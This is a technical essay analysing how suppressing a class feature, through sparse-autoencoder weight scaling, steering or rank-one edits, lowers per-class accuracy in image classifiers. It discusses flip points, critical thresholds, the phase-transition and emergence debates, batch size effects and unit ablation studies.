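Suppose an input is classified correctly at strength zero, but a rival class $k$ has a higher logit than the target at some strength $\beta_1$. The target's lead over $k$ is a straight-line function of $\beta$. Since the lead is positive at zero and negative at $\beta_1$, it slopes downwards and stays negative at every strength above $\beta_1$. A third class may overtake $k$ later, but the target remains behind $k$ and so cannot regain the highest logit.

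The same result follows from the geometry of the polyhedron, because steering moves the activations along a straight line, and a straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it. The proof also covers projection and output reweighting, where the strength is $-\ln\lambda$. For all three methods, accuracy on initially correct inputs can only fall or stay level as the strength increases.

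Confidence obeys a similar rule. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{d \ln p_t}{d\beta} = \bar a - a_t$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the rates $a_i$, weighted by the current probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards classes with low rates, so $\bar a$ never rises. The target's confidence may grow at first, if its main rivals are losing ground even faster, but once it starts to fall it keeps falling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a matching result for a simplified language model with linear logits. The probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then declines, and only the tokens that respond most strongly in either direction rise or fall throughout.

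The proof does not cover weight scaling, because weight scaling stops each weight at zero. Suppose that three activations contribute +3, −2 and +0.5 to church's lead over golf ball, and that their decoder entries are 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The lead starts at 1.5 and reaches zero at $\alpha = 1.5$, where the label flips. At $\alpha = 2$ the first activation has reached zero and the lead is −0.5. After that, only the second activation shrinks. Because it favoured golf ball, church's lead rises again, and the label returns to church at $\alpha = 3$.

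Flovik saw similar recoveries in some versions of ResNet-18, where accuracy on a class dropped and then partly returned at higher $\alpha$. Flovik hypothesizes that training with large batches of images leaves a network with more entangled features, which are harder to suppress separately. But entanglement alone would not return an initially correct image to its correct classification, because without the stop at zero, the logits would be linear in $\alpha$ and the proof would apply.

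### Inputs that start out wrong

A test set also contains target images that the unedited network mislabels. They have no flip point in the sense used so far, and they make the curve start below 100%, which lowers the half-accuracy point. Flovik's ResNet-18 labelled about 80% of images correctly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A class that starts at 80% reaches 50% once 37.5% of its initially correct images have flipped. If the flip points are normally distributed around 6, that happens at 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and at 5.4 with a standard deviation of 2. Dividing the whole curve by its starting accuracy corrects for this, as long as the mislabelled images stay wrong.

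Linear steering can raise a class's accuracy as well as lower it. Suppose a church image has a church logit of 3 and a golf ball logit of 3.5. If steering lowers the church logit by 0.8 per unit of strength and the golf ball logit by 1, the image becomes correct once the strength passes 2.5. The gain in accuracy can never exceed the share of images that were wrong at the start. A class that begins at 96% can therefore regain at most 4 percentage points, and any larger recovery requires a nonlinearity.

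### Many classes

With two classes, the label changes when the target's confidence falls to 50%, but with more classes the target can remain the top prediction at much lower confidence. If the target logit is 2 and 99 other classes have a logit of 0, the target's confidence is only 7%, yet it leads by a margin of 2. At the flip point the target is tied for first place, so with $K$ classes its confidence is between $1/K$ and one half, or between 10% and 50% for ten classes. The photograph's label flips at 39% under steering.

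A drop in average confidence to 50% is therefore a poor guide to where accuracy will fall. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in multiple-choice tests for language models. A model that gives the right answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4 scores a point if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong answers, but not if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A probability above 0.5 on the right answer guarantees the point, but it is hard to tell from a lower probability whether the model will score.

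They also measured the effect of this uncertainty. Using five families of models, they calculated how closely the score on each question correlated with the amount of computation used in training. On one science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. That share fell to 40% when the score was the right answer's probability relative to the other options, and switching to accuracy weakened the relationship further. Averaging over questions does not remove the effect, because a shift of probability between two wrong answers matters only if one of them is close to being chosen. Likewise, a researcher running a suppression experiment cannot work out the flip points from the target's probability alone, and also needs to record the rival logits for each image.

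### The choice of axis

The same flip points can produce a curve that drops sharply or gradually, depending on the horizontal axis. This is clearest with output reweighting. Suppose the margins of a class follow a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 2, as in the gradual case above.

| Factor $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength as $-\ln\lambda$ | 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
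| Accuracy | over 99.8% | 97% | 76% | 32% | 5% |

Accuracy barely changes over the first nine tenths of a linear axis from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 0$, then collapses at the end. Plotted against $-\ln\lambda$, the same values form a gentle S-shaped curve.

A logarithmic axis can also make a gradual fall look abrupt. With steering at the same flip points, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% between strengths of 3.4 and 8.6. This fall covers half of a linear axis from 0 to 10, but only a tenth of a logarithmic axis from 0.01 to 100. The ratio of the two strengths, 2.5 here and 1.24 for the class with a standard deviation of 0.5, is a safer measure of abruptness because it does not depend on the range of the axis or the unit of strength. The ratio changes if strength is replaced by its logarithm, so comparisons still need a common definition of strength.

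### Does the fall deserve to be called a phase transition?

Physicists use "phase transition" for changes such as water turning to steam, where a material's properties change abruptly at a critical temperature. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the term for sudden gains in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) applied it to tasks on which small models do no better than chance and models above some critical size do much better. Suppression curves look like the reverse, with accuracy holding and then falling suddenly, and the objections to calling gains in ability phase transitions also apply to these curves.

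In the best-known objection, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, it produces a completely correct five-token answer 3% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it succeeds 59% of the time. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden gains became gradual.

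In a set of tasks that other researchers had marked as emergent, more than 92% of the cases appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match of the whole answer, and the other, like per-class accuracy, gives a point only when the correct option has the highest probability.

They also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error declined smoothly with size. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a cut-off, a sudden "ability" appeared. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a general formula in which the reported accuracy is the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. In class suppression, the score is the margin and the threshold is zero.

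All-or-nothing scoring turns each image's gradual change into a step, but average accuracy falls steeply only if those steps occur at similar strengths. The two normally distributed classes show this, assuming two-way decisions and a loss of one unit of margin per unit of strength. Between strengths 5 and 7, accuracy in the narrow class, where margins are similar, drops from 98% to 2%, while average confidence drops only from 72% to 28%. In the wide class, where margins vary more, accuracy drops from 69% to 31% and average confidence from 65% to 35%, so the two curves are nearly the same.

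Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also noted that a change can look sudden when there are too few test items or too few model sizes. The same problems arise when suppressing a class, with suppression strengths in place of model sizes. With 50 test images, accuracy moves in steps of two percentage points, so it can look flat while the first images are approaching their flip points. A sweep that tests only strengths 0, 4 and 8 cannot distinguish a fall between 5 and 7 from an instantaneous one. They did not claim that every jump is an artefact, and they noted that people may reasonably prefer an all-or-nothing measure. Someone who needs a network to stop answering "church", for instance, cares which label it outputs.

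Later work has shown that the objection does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training. Performance rose sharply once the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

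The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) criticizes the smoother measures. If the correct answer to a sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The survey also points out that a logarithmic vertical axis can make a jump from below 10% to nearly 100% look smooth.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) explains sudden jumps in ability as models grow in a way that resembles the flip-point account. The researchers trained hundreds of small models of each size on addition, changing only the random seed. At many sizes, some models could handle longer sums and others could not, and the share that could grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump. Similarly, as a class is suppressed, each image's classification flips abruptly while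 the share classified correctly changes gradually. However, the models still formed two groups under a continuous error measure, whereas a single image's margin passes smoothly through zero.

Whether the fall in a suppression curve should be called a "phase transition" depends on how the continuous quantities that determine accuracy behave. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that an S-shaped performance curve is not enough and looks for breaks in continuous internal measurements. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents the dispute over emergence as one about unpredictability, and there is less reason to call a change emergent if a continuous measure makes it predictable. Suppression by linear steering at the last layer meets neither standard, because the margins have no jumps and anyone with the original logits and the weights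 can calculate the whole accuracy curve in advance.

The comparison with physics also fails because test images do not interact, since the network processes each one separately. Water boils abruptly because enormous numbers of molecules interact, and such transitions become sharper as the system grows. Adding more test images makes a suppression curve smoother but does not change its width.

For interventions inside the network, the question remains open, because later layers may absorb a small change but respond suddenly to a larger one. Plotting the margins of individual images against strength would help settle it. If the margins decline steadily while accuracy collapses, clustered flip points are enough to explain the collapse. If many margins drop suddenly at the same strength, the network's computation has changed abruptly, and the borrowed name would be better justified.

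## Measured curves and critical thresholds in image classifiers

Only measurement can show whether the flip points of a real class lie close together. Flovik measured suppression curves for each class in two image classifiers and found the plateau and steep fall in both. Flovik also proposes using a critical suppression threshold, calculated for each image, to measure how heavily the network relies on one feature. The threshold is harder to interpret than the curves because it can change even when none of the network's predictions do.

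### The set-up

Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Imagenette. Fine-tuning means further training a network that has already learned another task. Hugging Face's copy of Imagenette has 9,469 training images and 3,925 validation images. If the validation images were the test set, each class had about 390 test images, so one image would change its class's accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. The plateaus are therefore unlikely to result from having too few test images to show small changes in accuracy.

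The sparse autoencoder works on the last list of activations, just before the final linear layer. Its encoder and decoder are both linear, and training minimizes

$$\lVert A - \hat A \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert Z \rVert_1$$

$A$ holds the activations for all the images, $\hat A$ the rebuilt activations and $Z$ the feature values. The last term is the sum of the absolute feature values, weighted by $\lambda_1$, which is 0.001 for ResNet-18 and 0.01 for the vision transformer. If $\lambda_1$ is too low, several features respond to the same class and suppressing one of them has little effect. If it is too high, some classes have no active feature.

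In ResNet-18, Flovik found one dominant feature for each class and suppressed it by weight scaling, which shrinks the final-layer weights on activation $j$ by the factor $\max(0, 1-\alpha|c_j|)$. Because the factor uses the absolute value of $c_j$, the edit shrinks an activation that falls when the "church" feature rises, and so has a negative decoder entry, just as much as one that rises with the feature. Some of the activations that shrink may lower the church logit, and weakening those raises it.

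The first test used one photograph from outside Imagenette that shows both a church and a golf ball. The unedited network labelled it "church". Suppressing the "church" feature changed the label to "golf ball". Strengthening the "golf ball" feature, using the same formula with a plus sign, also changed the label to "golf ball". On the whole test set, suppressing the "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to near zero and left the other classes almost unchanged. The vision transformer gave the same result.

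### Ten classes, two networks

The curves for all ten ResNet-18 classes resemble the one for churches, with a level stretch followed by a steep fall, but the falls occur at different suppression strengths. In the vision transformer, they are spread over a wider range. Flovik shows these positions only in plots and gives no numbers in the text for the strength at which accuracy on any class starts to fall, the half-accuracy points or the critical thresholds, so readers cannot calculate from the text how abrupt the falls are.

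Flovik takes the differences between classes as a sign that some rely on their dominant feature more than others. Differences in the length of the decoder columns, which the autoencoder does not limit, could produce the same pattern. Doubling every decoder entry and halving every feature value halves the penalty in the autoencoder's loss, so the columns keep growing until training ends, which in this study was after 1,000 passes through the data.

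The autoencoders for the two networks also had different penalties and learning rates, so a half-accuracy point of 2 in one network and 4 in the other would be little evidence of which network relies more on its features. Multiplying each half-accuracy point by the length of the decoder column would remove this ambiguity.

### Why ten autoencoders give the same curve

Flovik trained ten autoencoders for ResNet-18, and each learned a different set of features. Yet the suppression curves for churches were nearly identical across all ten, and the same classes were hardest to suppress.

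Flovik relates this to earlier evidence that autoencoder features are stable, but that evidence is mixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared large autoencoders trained on language models. In one case, only 30% of 131,000 features were shared between random starts. Autoencoders that penalize absolute values, as Flovik's do, were more stable than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. The language-model autoencoders were also far larger than the ones for Imagenette, which has ten classes and where the original list has only 512 or 768 numbers.

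*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests how features can differ while their effects agree. It found that unstable features from different random starts lie in nearly the same subspace, which is the set of all directions made by combining a few given directions. Training seems to mix the same few directions differently each time.

For the curves to match, the dominant "church" feature probably has to recur in much the same form, even if weaker features do not. A shared subspace is not enough, because weight scaling uses the absolute entries of a single column, and those change when directions mix. For example, mixing $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in equal parts gives $(0.7, 0.7)$, which shrinks two activations where each original direction shrank one. Comparing the ten "church" columns directly would test whether the feature recurs.

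The autoencoder's random start made little difference across the repeats, but all of them used the same training recipe. Flovik notes that the value of $\lambda_1$ also affects the features and therefore the differences between classes.

### Steering and a rank-one edit

Activation steering with the same features also reduced the target class's accuracy to near zero and left the other classes mostly intact. Flovik swept the steering strength for all ten classes, and the curves resembled those from weight scaling. Weight scaling stops each weight at zero, but steering has no such stop, so the similarity is evidence that the plateau does not depend on it.

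Steering gives each image its own threshold because images start with different logits, and at the last layer the flip-point formula gives the threshold's exact value. Steering therefore shares the advantage Flovik claims for weight scaling, which is that its effect depends on the image and so can be used to diagnose single images.

The second comparison adapts ROME, a method for changing single facts in language models. Flovik takes the activations $k$ of one sample image of the target class, called the key, and chooses the logits $v^*$ that the edited layer should produce for it. These are the original logits with the target's replaced by a large negative number, such as −10. The edit is

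$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert k \rVert^2}$$

The added matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of $k$. Almost all of the change is in the target's row, because the desired logits for the other classes are nearly the same as their existing ones. For another image with activations $x$, the target logit changes by the amount chosen for the key image times $(k \cdot x)/(k \cdot k)$, so it falls most for images that resemble the key image.

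ROME also cut accuracy on churches to near zero with little effect on other classes. The comparison consists of confusion matrices before and after the edit, so it shows equal efficacy but provides no curve for judging potency. Lowering the desired target logit in steps from its original value to −10 would be an easy way to produce one.

### Four numbers for one photograph

The critical suppression threshold $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$ of an image is the strength at which its target logit, leaving out the bias, reaches zero:

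$$\sum_j w_{tj}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)\,x_j = 0$$

Until the first weight reaches zero, the left side falls in a straight line. It starts at $z_t = \sum_j w_{tj} x_j$ and loses $R_t = \sum_j |c_j|\, w_{tj}\, x_j$ per unit of strength. Extending the line to zero gives the linear estimate

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{z_t}{R_t}$$

Flovik also finds the threshold numerically by calculating the exact logit at a series of strengths and interpolating within the interval where it changes from positive to negative. The half-accuracy point, $\alpha_{50\%}$, comes from the suppression curve of the whole class.

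An invented example shows how far these numbers can differ. A photograph has activations (2, 1, 1), the weights are (2, 1, 0) for church and (0, 1, 1) for golf ball, the decoder entries are (1, 0.25, 0), and there are no biases. The church logit therefore starts at 5 and the golf ball logit at 2.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Church logit | Golf ball logit | Church logit on the straight line | Confidence in church |
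|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.88 | 1.88 | 2.88 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 27% |
| 1.18 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0 | 27% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −12 | 27% |

At first, the church logit loses 4.25 per unit of strength and the golf ball logit loses 0.25, so church's lead of 3 disappears at the flip point, $\alpha = 3/4 = 0.75$. A linear estimate, based on this initial rate, predicts that the church logit will fall from 5 to zero at $\alpha = 5/4.25 \approx 1.18$. But the first activation reaches zero at $\alpha = 1$ and cannot fall further. After that, only the second activation shrinks, at a quarter of the first's speed, so the church logit doesn't reach zero until $\alpha = 4$, more than five times the flip point.

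Even at 4, the church logit only reaches zero, because no negative term is left to lower it further. A search for a change from positive to negative could miss this photograph. If the church weight on the third activation were −0.1, the logit would cross zero at 3.6.

If a class consisted entirely of copies of this photograph, its half-accuracy point would be 0.75. More generally, if the network initially classifies every image in a class correctly and no image flips back, the half-accuracy point is the median flip point. The median critical threshold is not linked to accuracy in this way.

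The numbers also cover different images. The half-accuracy point includes every test image of the class, while the critical threshold applies only to images whose target logit is positive at strength zero. Flovik intends this condition to select images that the network already assigns to the class, but some misclassified images also meet it because a positive logit need not be the highest one.

Two further conditions remove images that resist suppression. The linear estimate leaves out images for which $R_t$ is zero or negative, and the numerical version leaves out images whose logit never crosses zero. If the logit never crosses zero for 40% of a class's images, the median critical threshold describes only the other 60%, and the class looks easier to suppress than it is.

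### Does a logit of zero mean anything?

Flovik describes the critical threshold as the point where the evidence for the class is entirely gone. In the example, though, the prediction does not change when the church logit reaches zero. Between strengths 1 and 4, both logits fall by 0.75 and the confidence in church stays at 27%.

Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the softmax probabilities nor which logit is highest. The same list of numbers can therefore be added to every class's weights without changing any label or probability. Weight scaling shrinks these added numbers equally for all classes, so the original and altered networks give the same labels and probabilities for every image at every strength. Their critical thresholds can still be very different. In the next table, only the third weight in the example changes, by the same amount for church and golf ball.

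| Added to both third weights | Flip point | Linear estimate | Exact zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 4 |
| +1 | 0.75 | 1.41 | Never |

The four networks cannot be told apart by their outputs. The training images don't favor any of them either, because the loss depends on the logits only through softmax. The random starting weights and any penalty on large weights determine which network training produces.

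A simple correction is to subtract the average of all the classes' weights from each class's weights, so that the logits without biases average zero on every image. A target logit of zero then means that the target class is at the average, so it can't be ahead of every other class. Biases aside, the label has therefore flipped at or before the critical threshold. In the example, the correction moves the threshold to 0.75, which is the flip point. With more than two classes, the threshold and the flip point can still differ, because the highest logit among the other classes is usually above average.

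A more direct measure would apply the numerical search to the margin instead of the target logit. This would find each image's flip point, with the biases included, without further information from the network. The corresponding linear estimate is the smallest value of $(z_t - z_k)/(R_t - R_k)$ over the rivals $k$ whose logits fall more slowly than the target's, with the biases included in the $z$ terms. For the photograph it gives 0.75, which is exact because no weight has reached zero by then. Flovik acknowledges that using the target logit alone is an approximation and defends it as a practical proxy for sensitivity.

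### Is the linear estimate a lower bound?

Flovik also describes the linear estimate as a lower bound on the exact threshold. The difference between the exact logit and the straight line decides whether that holds:

$$\sum_{j:\;\alpha|c_j| > 1} w_{tj}\,x_j\,\bigl(\alpha|c_j| - 1\bigr)$$

The sum is over the clipped weights, which are those that have already reached zero. On the straight line, these weights would have continued past zero and changed sign. If the clipped terms originally supported the class, as in the photograph, the exact logit lies above the line and reaches zero later, so the estimate is a lower bound.

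If the clipped terms originally counted against the class, the logit instead reaches zero at a smaller $\alpha$ than the linear estimate. Suppose three activations contribute +4, −1 and −1 to the church logit, and their decoder entries are 1, 2 and 0. The logit starts at 2 and $R_t$ is also 2, so the linear estimate is 1. As $\alpha$ increases, the second activation's negative contribution shrinks, which slows the logit's fall until that activation reaches zero at $\alpha = 0.5$. After that the logit is $4(1-\alpha) - 1$, which crosses zero at 0.75, so the estimate is too high by a third.

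The bound is certain if all the clipped contributions are positive, and the estimate is exact if nothing is clipped before the logit reaches zero. Real networks have weights of both signs, so some clipped contributions may be negative. Flovik's plots compare the distributions of the two thresholds over each class, so they can show that the estimate is usually lower, but not that it is lower for every image.

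### Why the estimates diverge in the vision transformer

For ResNet-18, Flovik found that the linear estimate, the numerical threshold and the half-accuracy point agreed well. Leaving biases aside, the agreement between the numerical threshold and the half-accuracy point implies that the strongest rival class's logit was also near zero when the typical image's prediction flipped. For the vision transformer, the linear estimate and the half-accuracy point were both well below the numerical threshold.

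Flovik provides direct evidence about the first gap by calculating $1 - \alpha_{\text{crit}}|c_j|$ for each image and activation. This value is negative if the weights on that activation have been clipped by the time the logit reaches zero. Nearly all the values were positive for ResNet-18, but a large share were negative for the vision transformer, so the straight line stopped describing its logit accurately before the logit reached zero.

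The calculation pools all pairs of images and activations, so it slightly overstates how often the linear formula is exact for ResNet-18. If 1% of an image's 512 activations in that network are clipped, the formula is no longer exact for that image, even though 99% of its values are positive. Still, a few clipped terms may make little difference, and the contrast between the two networks is clear.

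The gap between the numerical threshold and the half-accuracy point is unexplained, but one hypothesis concerns the geometry of the transformer's activations. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) altered images in 50 small steps along a direction designed to cause errors and tracked the last list of activations. The activations moved in nearly a straight line in two convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-18, but turned sharply during the first steps in ViT-B/16 and another transformer.

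That curvature arises between the pixels and the last activations. Flovik's edit takes those activations as given, and the logits then change in straight segments as $\alpha$ grows in both kinds of network, so the curvature cannot bend the edit's path. It could still matter indirectly. Kim and colleagues argue that transformer activations often lie close to a boundary with another class, which the curved path misses at first. Weight scaling moves along straight segments and might reach such a boundary early, but Flovik did not measure how far the fine-tuned network's activations were from one.

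Another hypothesis is that vision transformers give less confident and more evenly distributed logits, so a smaller change is enough for a rival class to overtake the target. Flovik cites *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which compared 180 image models and found vision transformers among the best calibrated. Good calibration does not imply low confidence, since a calibrated network that labels 99% of images correctly has an average confidence of 99%. Kim and colleagues did find ViT-B/16 underconfident, but on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, from which Imagenette is drawn.

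Low confidence alone could not produce the gap. Minderer and colleagues adjust confidence by multiplying all the logits by one number. This leaves every label unchanged, along with every flip point and critical threshold, since the latter two depend on ratios between logits. The gap could arise if the strongest rival's logit is high relative to the target's. Recording the rival logits at the flip point would show whether they are in fact higher for the transformer.

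Flovik's remaining suggestion is entanglement, meaning that several features contribute to the same class. Suppressing one of them may let a rival overtake the target while the other features keep the target logit above zero. Entanglement would fit the direction of the gap, but so would a constant shared by all the logits, which would raise the critical threshold without moving any flip point. Subtracting the average weights and recalculating would distinguish the two explanations.

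### Curves that level off or recover

Some accuracy curves level off above zero. Flovik's account of the vision transformer is inconsistent on this point. Flovik reports that all ten classes reached near-zero accuracy, but also refers to curves in the same plot that level off above zero at high strengths. Both could be true if the remaining accuracy is small, but Flovik gives no values.

The clearer exceptions come from further versions of ResNet-18, which Flovik fine-tuned with different starting weights and training settings. The classes that resisted suppression varied between versions, so a class's resistance does not depend on its images alone. In some versions, certain classes lost only part of their accuracy. In a few, accuracy fell and then partly recovered as suppression grew stronger.

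Weight scaling easily produces a plateau in the accuracy curve, because once the activations with large decoder entries have reached zero, the rest shrink slowly. Images that still have the target label at that point can keep it over a long range of suppression strengths. They usually lose it at extreme strengths, where only the biases determine the label.

Accuracy on a class then ends at either 0% or 100%, so a curve that levels off at 30% has usually not reached its end. The class with the largest bias ends at 100%, so if its accuracy falls at moderate strengths, it must recover later. This may explain any recovery that Flovik saw, depending on how far the sweep went. Recoveries can also happen much earlier, when the edit keeps weakening evidence for a rival after the evidence for the target is gone.

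Flovik compares these curves to a pattern in adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a network mislabel it. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) found that such attacks strengthen some activations and weaken others. The resemblance is loose because suppression by weight scaling does not strengthen any activations. A class can regain the highest score only because the scores of competing classes fall by more than its own.

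### The effect of batch size

Batch size, one of the training settings Flovik varied, strongly affected the curves. A network updates its weights after each batch of training images. With batches of 8 to 16 images during fine-tuning, moderate suppression reduced every class to near-zero accuracy, and the ten curves lay close together. With batches of 64 to 128, the curves spread out, many critical thresholds rose, and only some classes could be fully suppressed.

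Flovik's hypothesis draws on a long-running debate about how large batches affect training. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, found that large batches lead to sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the training error steeply. Small batches led to flat minima and to networks that did better on new images. Flovik's hypothesis is that features are entangled at sharp minima and more separate at flat ones, which makes them easier to suppress individually.

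Flovik's batch sizes do not match this evidence well, because even the "large" ones would be small by the standard of Keskar and colleagues, who count 32 to 512 images as small. They compared batches of 256 with batches of 10% of the training data, which would be about 950 images for Imagenette. In the two networks for which they give a turning point, accuracy on new data dropped markedly only above batch sizes of about 500 in one and 15,000 in the other. The turning point varies by network and dataset, so the effect could still appear at smaller batch sizes in a fine-tuned ResNet-18, but showing this would require measuring sharpness in these networks.

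Sharpness is also an unreliable measure. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) points out that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's error unchanged but can make the measured sharpness arbitrarily large. Both papers try to explain accuracy on new data, so inferring separate features from flat minima needs its own evidence.

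Hoffer and colleagues offer a rival explanation. In their experiments, networks trained with large batches did worse because they received fewer weight updates, and longer training removed the difference. With 9,469 training images, one pass through Imagenette gives 1,184 updates at a batch size of 8 and 74 at 128. If Flovik's networks all made the same number of passes, the small-batch ones received up to 16 times as many updates.

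Hoffer and colleagues also found that weights move further from their starting values as updates accumulate. A network fine-tuned with few updates may therefore keep more of the features from its earlier task, and several of these may support the same class. Suppressing that class through a single feature would then be hard even if sharp minima played no role. Fine-tuning with batches of 128 for 16 times as many passes would test this explanation. If the curves then moved closer together, the number of updates would be the more likely cause.

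The rise in critical thresholds needs a further check, because each version of ResNet-18 requires its own autoencoder and the lengths of the decoder columns may differ. A difference in length would stretch or compress the $\alpha$ axis, but would not by itself leave a class partly suppressed over a sufficiently wide sweep. Incomplete suppression is therefore stronger evidence than the rise in thresholds that batch size changes how the network represents its classes.

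## Redundancy and the removal of units one after another

In some versions of Flovik's ResNet-18, some classes kept part of their accuracy even when their main feature was strongly suppressed. One possible reason is redundancy. The network can still recognize a class after losing one unit if other units carry enough evidence for it. Researchers can test for redundancy by setting units to zero one after another and recording accuracy on the class after each removal.

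Suppose a classifier scores "church" 3 points above "golf ball" on a photograph, and units A and B each contribute 2 points to that lead. Removing either unit alone reduces the lead to 1, so the label stays "church", but removing both reduces it to −1 and changes the label to "golf ball". A might detect steeples and B stained glass, so neither replaces the other. There is more evidence for "church" than is needed for that label, which can be called surplus.

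In another network, A and B might both detect steeples, and a later layer might add 4 to the lead if at least one of them is active. B is then a backup for A. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the lead, but removing both reduces it by 4.

The label changes at the second removal in both networks, so accuracy can't show whether a network has surplus evidence or a backup. The first removal lowers the margin only in the network with surplus evidence, so measuring the margin distinguishes the two.

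### The early ablation studies

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues found pairs of units that behave like A and B. They trained a tiny network, with 20 units in its first hidden layer, to recognize handwritten digits, and it classified 94.6% of the test digits correctly. Removing the most important unit from that layer lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing any one of four others hardly changed it.

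They then removed units two at a time. For one pair, removing both units made the network misclassify more than half of the 6s. It had classified those same images correctly when either unit was removed alone. They conclude that the two units represent the same features. However, the result would be the same if the units represented different features and together provided more evidence than the network needed. They report accuracies rather than margins, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

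Zhou and colleagues studied a larger network, AlexNet, trained to classify places into 365 classes. Removing one unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, although other researchers had found that units specialised for one class matter little to overall accuracy. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

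They also removed units from this layer one after another, greedily choosing at each step the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on a given class the most, and repeated this for every class. On average, removing the first five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. The classes started at about 51% on average, so this left about 23% after five removals and less than 11% after ten. Removing units at random had a negligible effect.

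Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a single class. For ski resorts, the top four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
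|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The ski resort figures are accuracies on a balanced two-way test, not per-class accuracies. If the test is scored by the network's top label, and the network almost never labels another scene "ski resort", the first three figures correspond to per-class accuracies of about 63%, 28% and 7%.

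The other classes behaved similarly. Removing each class's own top 20 units reduced accuracy on the two-way test to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. The remaining 492 units can therefore do little to replace the top 20 for a typical class. Any substantial redundancy must lie within the top 20, and some of the layer's units overlap. For instance, more than one detects airplanes.

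### Do these curves have a plateau?

In both the AlexNet averages and the ski resort figures, the earliest removals lowered accuracy the most per unit. In AlexNet, the first five removals lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points each, and the next five by about half as much each. For ski resorts, accuracy on the two-way test fell by an average of 4.4 points for each of the first four units removed and 0.7 points for each of the next 16. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so the early losses are not merely the result of picking units that looked important by chance.

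The order of removal explains much of this shape. In an invented layer of 100 units, only five support a class. They add 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to the class's margin on every image. Before any removal, the margins are normally distributed with mean 6 and standard deviation 2. The table compares removing the strongest units first with removing units at random. In the middle column, each of the five has a backup, and the researcher removes each unit and then its backup.

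| Units removed | Strongest first | Strongest first, with backups | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.8% | over 99.8% | over 99.8% |
| 1 | 93% | over 99.8% | over 99% |
| 2 | 69% | 93% | over 99% |
| 3 | 40% | 93% | over 99% |
| 4 | 23% | 69% | over 99% |
| 5 | 16% | 69% | over 99% |
| 6 | 16% | 40% | 99% |

When the researcher removes the strongest units first, accuracy falls below 50% at the third removal without backups and at the sixth with them. When the researcher removes units at random, accuracy is still about 75% after half the layer is gone. Strongest-first removal causes losses earlier, redundancy delays them, and random removal spreads them over the whole layer, so a plateau in the accuracy curve may come from the removal order alone.

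The effect of removing units also depends on the starting margins. If the margins in the example were centred on zero, the class would start at 50% accuracy, and removing the strongest unit would cut that to 7%. AlexNet also started near 50%, so many of its images probably had small margins. Flovik's networks had only ten classes to separate, which may have left larger margins and helped produce their plateaus.

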